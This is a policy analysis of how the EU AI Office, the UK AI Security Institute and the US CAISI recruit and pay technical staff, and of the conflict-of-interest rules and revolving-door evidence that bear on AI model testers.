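The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the promise that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June 2024. The Office took about two years longer to reach that number. The early 2025 estimate comes from a European Business Review opinion piece that called the Office massively understaffed, so its author had a reason to count strictly.

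The figures in the last two rows are more reliable because they come from the Commission. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a reply to the European Parliament from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Soares got the July figures from a Commission official. The safety unit may have lost a few people between the two dates, or the Commission may have counted staff differently.

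In autumn 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have taken it to about 160. The following July it had 145. It may have missed its hiring target, or it may have hired all 35 and lost 15 others. These problems would need different remedies, but the Commission hasn't published how many people joined and left.

Total headcount is also a poor guide to enforcement staffing, because the Office's other units promote AI research and innovation. Regulation and safety together had 72 people in July 2026, half of the total, and not all of them work on the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the evaluation unit.

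Press reports differ on the next group of recruits. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies as enforcement started. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed hiring them and that the hiring depended on the 2027 budget. The Commission's call for about 40 contract agents in 2027 fits Soares's account much better.

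The plan may also have shrunk. In November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office wanted another 53 people, partly to take over enforcement work from national authorities. It's unclear whether the 38 are what remains of that plan or a separate request.

If all 38 joined the two enforcement units and nobody left, those units would have 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Both numbers come from people who want stronger enforcement, so they aren't neutral measures of need, but the Commission's plan falls well short of them.

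### Two senior posts

The AI safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

Hiring the lead scientific adviser took even longer. The adviser guides the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially how it tests them. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission looked for a candidate among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission was unlikely to find one there, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other scientists.

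The Commission invited outside applications, with a deadline in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported in May that the search was still going on. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). By then the Office had been open for about 25 months, and 19 months had passed since the application deadline.

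A contract agent can't head a unit, so better contract-agent rules would not have filled the safety post. That makes the 18-month delay harder to excuse. The Commission needed one experienced manager for a job that its own officials could do, and it had known since at least May 2024 that the Office would have a safety unit. The adviser's job was harder to fill, since few scientists of that standing will leave a university for a Brussels administration.

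### Pay, tax and children

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu three examples of what technology specialists would earn at the AI Office. All assume that the recruit moves to Belgium and lives with a partner.

| Recruit | Net pay per month | Net pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' experience, no children | €4,180 | €50,160 |
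| More than five years' experience, no children | €4,670 | €56,040 |
| More than five years' experience, two children under six | €6,170 | €74,040 |

These amounts are after tax. Contract agents pay income tax to the EU instead of to Belgium, and usually pay less than they would in the Belgian system. They may also receive family allowances and an expatriation allowance, which is for people who move to the country for the job. A researcher who already lives in Brussels may not qualify for the expatriation allowance, and could take home less than a colleague who moves from Lisbon to do the same work.

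In these examples, having two small children adds €1,500 a month, about three times what the additional years of experience add. The allowances help families with the cost of moving but do little to attract single engineers with rare skills.

An employee in Britain would need a gross salary of about £66,000 to take home €56,040 (at €1.15 to the pound and before pension contributions). That salary is close to the bottom of AISI's technical pay range. The Brussels pay would compare better for a parent of two. Recent AI Office advertisements that Transformer examined offered between $55,000 and $120,000, or about €46,500 to €101,000 at the article's exchange rate, but that range may include jobs for temporary agents and officials.

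Experience has little effect on starting pay because each grade covers such a wide range of it. A graduate-level contract agent with less than five years' experience normally starts at grade 13, one with between five and 17 years at grade 14, and one with 17 or more at grade 16. An engineer with six years' experience would therefore start on the same basic salary as one with 16.

András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, told Transformer that these rigid scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from companies. The 2017 decision gives it slightly more, because a department can ask to put a recruit in a higher grade on the basis of "labour market conditions", and the scale for this group runs up to grade 18. AI safety researchers are an obvious case for this rule. The AI Office doesn't mention the rule in its 2026 notices, so candidates are unlikely to know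 they might get a better offer.

### Why hiring has been slow

Several of the usual explanations come from Transformer's interviews. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries were good by most standards but could not compete with those of AI companies. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, said candidates took other jobs while waiting. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said there were very few European AI specialists and many preferred cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

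None of them gave figures for how many candidates had refused or withdrawn, or why. Uuk's employer campaigns for stronger AI regulation and funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. But the 2024 timetable supports what he says about delay, since it scheduled interviews up to six months after the deadline.

Every job notice includes the citizenship rule, which matters most when the Office competes with AISI. A German researcher can apply to both, but an Indian or Canadian researcher can apply only to AISI. Britain can therefore recruit from the EU's pool of candidates as well as its own, while the EU can't recruit British citizens.

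Transformer also reports pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, but the evidence for this is weaker. Baneth thought it was an unspoken political preference and knew of no fixed rule. In its 2026 notice for legal officers, the Commission encourages people from 14 under-represented countries to apply, but it reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. The list includes Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and Sweden, so a preference for these countries would still let recruiters choose from a large share of Europe's engineers.

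Money is the best-documented constraint, at least for the next round. The Commission states in its call that it may cancel the 2027 posts if the budget doesn't cover them. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with AISI's initial £100 million, but the two sums may cover different periods.

The budget determines how many posts exist, citizenship and location limit who applies, and slow selection and low pay reduce how many accept. In 2026 the budget probably mattered most, because the Commission could not fill posts it had no money for. In 2024 it had posts to fill but took months to interview people, so slow selection mattered more that year. Higher pay would have helped recruit the most sought-after researchers, but 27 technology specialists accepted the existing salaries.

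### Who came and who left

The Office has attracted some of the people it wanted. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first member of its safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

Transformer found on LinkedIn that at least two members of the AI Office had moved the other way, to AISI, in 2025. Losing two people out of about 125 is a small loss, but it would be more serious if both came from the safety unit. The article doesn't give their jobs or their reasons for leaving. They may have wanted more money, more research or to live in London.

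The Office may lose more staff later. If most of the 27 technology specialists started around the end of 2024, those who remain will reach the six-year limit around late 2030, and the recruits of 2027 will reach it in 2033. The Commission can avoid a sudden gap by starting to replace the first group in 2029, or by holding an internal competition that lets the best of them become officials.

### The case for doing it this way

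The Commission gives a good reason for its database, which is to guarantee "equal access to all". Anyone who meets the conditions can register and respond to a public call. British exceptions and American loans offer no such guarantee. The EU's procedure gives people without contacts in the Office a better chance, but it doesn't eliminate favouritism, since recruiters decide who the "best matches" are and notify only the candidates they want to interview.

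Six years is also longer than AISI's exceptions or American staff loans normally allow, so the Office should have fewer people to replace each year, but only if it reliably renews its one-year contracts and people believe that it will.

The Office's position is also more secure than its staff's. Unlike the British Taskforce and CAISI, it does not depend heavily on one politician's support. The AI Act requires the EU to supervise AI models, and a new Commission president could not drop that duty without changing the law. Amendments in 2026 did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

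The AI Office opened with a strong legal basis but too few specialists. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. AISI hired specialists quickly, though it still has no comparable law to enforce.

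### Help from outside

The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. They serve two-year terms and advise both the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers with ten members on the panel, says the panel's subjects include both the dangers of advanced models and methods for testing them. The panel can also formally alert the Office to a model that it considers a risk to the EU.

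The panel can give the Office advice from experts it could never afford to employ full time. A professor can advise on how to test for loss of human control without leaving her university or living on a contract agent's salary. But 60 part-time advisers cannot do as much work as 60 staff. The panel had met only once by the end of July, and the Office's own staff still have to run the tests, read companies' documents and draft decisions that will hold up in court.

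Other EU bodies can take on some of the technical work. Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. ENISA can help most with cyberattack risks and much less with risks from biological weapons or manipulation.

The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A testing company can provide a complete team for a few months, as ARC Evals did for the British Taskforce, and its employees don't have to sit the EU's multiple-choice test. The company could in principle use specialists whom the Office can't hire because of their nationality. However, Lawfare describes outsiders qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as even scarcer than the Office's own staff, and many of them already work for the companies that make those models. The Office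 would also need its own experts to write a good contract and notice wrong results, so it has to hire enough of these experts before it can rely on contractors.

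## Conflicts of interest when staff move between AI companies and government

People who test AI models for a government have often worked at an AI company, and many will work at one afterwards. The industry could capture a testing body through them in three ways. A tester may own shares in a company or still be employed by one. She may hope that a company will hire her later. Or, after years in the industry, she may take its view of which risks matter for granted.

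Current financial interests are most common among outside chairs, who may be investors, and people whose companies keep their jobs open, such as some British secondees and Tech Force managers. Staff lent to the American government by universities and non-profits carry less of this risk, unless the lender itself sells evaluations. A researcher who resigns and sells her shares before joining the government no longer has such an interest.

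Fixed terms give staff more reason to please companies that might hire them next, especially on AISI's 24-month appointments. A professor on loan has less reason to do so because her university will take her back. AISI's pay allowance may make staff less tempted to leave, but it doesn't lengthen their contracts.

A shared outlook is most likely where a body finds its staff through personal contacts, as the Taskforce did and as exceptions to open competition allow. ProMarket describes how one might develop at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. SEC lawyers are in close contact with lawyers who defend companies, but rarely meet those who sue companies on behalf of investors. They may come to distrust investors' lawsuits without anyone offering them a favour. AI testers who mostly talk to company engineers could change in a similar way, and staff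 paid for by a foundation may bring the foundation's outlook with them. A disclosure form can't deal with this, partly because the outlook may be correct. For example, an engineer from OpenAI may call a test unrealistic because they know more about the model.

### The rules in London, Washington and Brussels

The three governments handle present interests in broadly similar ways, but they differ on what staff may do after they leave.

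| Type of staff | Company interests while in post | Limits after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| UK civil servant | The department decides what she must sell or stay out of | For one year, or two if senior, she needs approval for some jobs |
| US federal employee | She commits a crime if she works on a matter that affects her own or her employer's finances, or takes outside pay for her government work | She can join any company, but can never represent it to the government on a specific case she handled |
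| US special government employee | The same rule on matters applies, but she may keep an outside salary | The same permanent ban applies, but brief service can exempt her from some shorter ones |
| EU contract agent | She must report a conflict and stay out of the matter, and can't hold an interest in a supervised company that might impair her independence | For two years she must tell the Commission about new jobs, and it can forbid or restrict those related to her recent work |

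In Britain, an independent committee called ACOBA advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior former officials until it closed on 13 October 2025. According to the UK government's *ACOBA's closure* (2025), the Civil Service Commission now handles the officials and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards handles the ministers, so the Commission has a role when people leave the civil service as well as when they join. But its head, Stuart, wrote in *Advising on exits* (2025) that departments deal with the vast majority of applications.

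Under the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, most officials must apply for approval to take an outside job only in certain situations. These include having dealt with the new employer in their last two years of service and having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI researcher who has tested models from several companies would probably have to apply before joining any of them. Her department could then make her wait, ban her from lobbying the government, or keep her out of part of the new employer's business.

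Departments publish decisions about departing staff only for senior civil servants and their equivalents, so the public may never hear about decisions on AISI's engineers, who seem to rank lower. The Civil Service Commission listed one research engineer at a director's level when AISI hired her, but it's unclear whether she would be treated as having that rank when she leaves. The rules explicitly cover staff on fixed-term contracts but don't mention people whom a company has lent to the civil service. Limits on them may have to come from the secondment agreement.

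The American rules are tougher because they are part of the criminal code. Section 208 bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. It applies to a prospective employer as soon as talks begin, but doesn't cover an official who merely hopes for an offer.

Special government employees are people an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They are easier to recruit from companies because section 209, the ban on outside pay, doesn't apply to them, so they can keep their company salaries. An engineer from Google could advise CAISI for three months while Google paid her, but because section 208 still applies, she generally could not work on an evaluation of Google's models.

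The EU's Staff Regulations were written for permanent officials, but their conflict rules also apply to contract agents. The Commission can forbid a new job if it relates to the person's work in the last three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests. This is a strong power over people whom the AI Office hires for one year at a time. The Office could choose not to renew a technology specialist's contract, and the Commission could then object to her most obvious next job.

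### Shares that an engineer doesn't own yet

Suppose a private AI company has promised an engineer $400,000 of shares, which she will receive in equal parts over the next two years if she stays (invented figures). CAISI wants her for six months. If she resigns from the company, she loses the $400,000, or about $67,000 for each month she works for the government. For a four-year job, the same loss would be about $8,000 a month.

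Employees who take leave from an AI company to work in government, as Tech Force managers do, may keep receiving shares but have to stay out of matters that affect the company. They can't remove the conflict by selling, because they don't yet own the shares they are due to receive. Even the shares they already own may be hard to sell quickly, since private companies often restrict sales.

Under American tax law, ordinary federal employees who have to sell shares because of a conflict can postpone the tax on their gains by moving the money into approved investments. Special government employees, who serve for the shortest time, can't do this and may face an immediate tax bill. Limits on later work may also put people off serving because, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, they could apply long after a brief period of service.

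Fixing the sale price at the date of appointment, as the British government did for Hogarth, works only for shares someone already owns. For promised shares, the company could pay the engineer a fixed sum to cancel them before she starts, but it would then be deciding how much to give someone who might soon test its products. If the payment was unusually large, US ethics rules could also keep her out of cases involving the company for two years, which is longer than her six months at CAISI.

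### Evidence from other regulators

Economists have tested two opposite hypotheses about officials who hope for a job in industry. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, officials go easy on companies to please a future employer. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, they are tough, because difficult cases let them develop and display their skills (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*).

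The study compared the later careers of SEC lawyers who brought civil cases over misleading accounts with three measures of how those cases ended (Hayes, 2015, *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*). An early version covered 336 lawyers and the years 1990 to 2007 (Treasury & Risk, 2012). Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, and were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant.

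This supports the human capital hypothesis, but only for cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. If a lawyer dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer, that investigation would not appear in the data.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a much larger sample, the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators, from the Federal Reserve to state agencies. About 10% moved between regulation and industry each year, according to the economist John Cochrane (2014). The researchers then compared these moves with how strictly regulators in each state enforced the rules.

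More people both joined and left regulators during periods of intense enforcement, although the increase in departures was much smaller. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, we might instead expect people to leave mostly when enforcement was weak. The researchers prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people learn the rules in government and banks pay them for that knowledge, which is presumably worth most when enforcement is strict. But the study measured staff movements across whole states, so it could not rule out that an individual examiner had done a bank a favour.

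In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found signs of favouritism among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether to grant patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which makes it less likely that the examiners granted more patents simply because they knew one employer's technology unusually well. They also concluded that the leniency lowered the quality of patents.

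*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on the SEC's staff inconclusive, but the three studies suggest that the kind of work matters. A lawyer can build a public reputation by winning a hard case against a company. A patent examiner's toughness is much less visible to employers, and a firm that wants patents has little reason to value it.

### How far this applies to AI testers

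These findings apply most directly to the AI Office, which can fine companies. AISI and CAISI can't, but a lenient tester there could still help a company by choosing an easier test, stopping the search for weaknesses too early or describing a serious failure in mild language. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that such institutes can work more closely with industry because other agencies regulate it, but also warns that a friendly voluntary relationship could make governments less willing to regulate. A mild test report could therefore do harm even when nobody is deciding on a fine.

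Like the SEC lawyers, testers can improve their job prospects by being tough, because an AI company that wants to protect its models has good reason to hire someone whose thorough testing found a way around their safeguards. But this incentive depends on employers learning what the tester found. The company whose model she tested will know, but its competitors may have to rely on published reports. AP reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which removes one way its staff could benefit from being tough.

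In other respects, testers are closer to patent examiners. Much of their work is technical judgement that outsiders can't easily check. They also have fewer possible employers than a banking lawyer or an engineer with a general degree. If a tester annoys one of five leading companies, she may lose her chance at a fifth of the best-paid jobs in her field. I would therefore give the patent study more weight for testing bodies than its subject might suggest, especially where results stay secret.

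Companies can also influence AISI by controlling access to their models. AISI has no legal right to test a model before its release, so a company can refuse. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. A manager at AISI might soften a report to keep this access even if nobody on the team owned shares or wanted another job, and conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent that.

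### Who has moved

Many leaders of these bodies have worked at AI companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has drawn research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who also came from OpenAI, split her time between AISI and Downing Street after she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

Some people have gone the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. For Britain, the best public record is the list of decisions on departing senior officials. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice 2025* includes three moves from the department to AI businesses:

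| Official | Last government post | New employer | Gap between jobs | Lobbying ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic | 18 days | One year |
| Imran Shafi | Director, AI opportunities and policy | Nscale, which builds data centres | Start date not given | One year |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | Anthropic | None; he started the next day | None listed |

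None of the job titles mentions AISI. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice 2026* (2026), which covers the first three months of that year, lists no move to an AI company. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice, January 2023 to September 2024* lists only one move to a large technology company, by a director who left for IBM. But these lists leave out junior staff, so junior AISI engineers could have joined AI companies without appearing in them.

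McGregor also had to avoid all contact with the British government for three months. After that, she could work on the government's cooperation agreement with Anthropic and on anything else where their interests were "aligned". This permission is broad for someone in external affairs, because a company can usually argue that its interests match the government's. Lowe, who joined Anthropic's technical staff, was less likely to lobby anyone. The important condition for him was the ban on using confidential information from his government job, and compliance with that is very hard to check.

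The department may not have given every case much thought. In its published decision on an official moving to Universities UK, a lobby group for universities, it left a placeholder where the employer's name should be and gave the length of the lobbying ban as both six months and one year.

Politicians and their advisers have also moved to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who created the Taskforce, asked ACOBA for advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to its *Advice Letter*. Liam Booth-Smith, his former chief of staff, attended a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. ACOBA considered it significant that Booth-Smith only observed the meeting and took no decisions specific to Anthropic. Neither man tested models, so the concern is more about their contacts and knowledge of government than about biased test results.

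Matt Clifford's case shows how much management a current conflict of interest can require. He sat on AISI's advisory board, and in January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. Under the terms in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he could not make new investments in AI companies while he was the Prime Minister's adviser. He also had to stay out of his venture capital firm's investment decisions until ten weeks after that job ended. Ten weeks is a short time, because an adviser may know about a government plan many months before ministers announce it.

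Clifford's plan to work for Anthropic while chairing the research funder ARIA needed further rules. The responsible minister wrote that officials heard of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford agreed to stay for two months after resigning, and during that time the department banned any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required a report every two weeks. The ban applied to the whole agency, whereas standing aside normally restricts only the person with the conflict.

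There is no publicly documented case of a conflict of interest changing a test result or decision at AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. The critics who worry about White House influence over CAISI give no example of an altered finding, and The Next Web reports that nobody has accused Clifford of anything improper. This is only mildly reassuring, because a biased choice of test would look much like an ordinary technical judgement, and outsiders can't compare a published result with one kept secret. The absence of known cases would be stronger evidence if these bodies published more of their methods and results.

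### The cost of keeping company people out

A government could avoid many of these conflicts by refusing to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company, but that would rule out most of the people who know how to test the latest models. At AISI, such a ban would have excluded Leung and several research leaders.

MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the US government's CAISI lost Collin Burns as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

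Lucca and his colleagues warned that limits on movement between banks and regulators could also make it even harder for regulators to attract and keep talented people. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who began working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

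Narrower rules leave more staff available for testing, provided that governments define them carefully. Suppose a team has 12 testers, four from each of three AI companies. If testers must avoid only their former employer's models, eight can work on any test. If they must also avoid competing models, because the results might help or hurt their former employer, none can. US ethics rules take the narrower approach for people who have cut their financial ties. They generally bar new officials from cases involving a former employer for one year, and the agency can make exceptions.

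A paid waiting period could reduce some of the risk when a tester leaves. The British rules allow departments to pay people during the wait if no other suitable government work is available. For an AISI engineer on £145,000, three months would cost about £36,000 before pension and payroll costs. The wait would make her knowledge of competitors' unreleased models less valuable, since some of those models would come out in the meantime. It would do little to stop the hope of a job from influencing her while she was still testing, so AISI would also need a second person to check any result that could help or hurt a likely employer.
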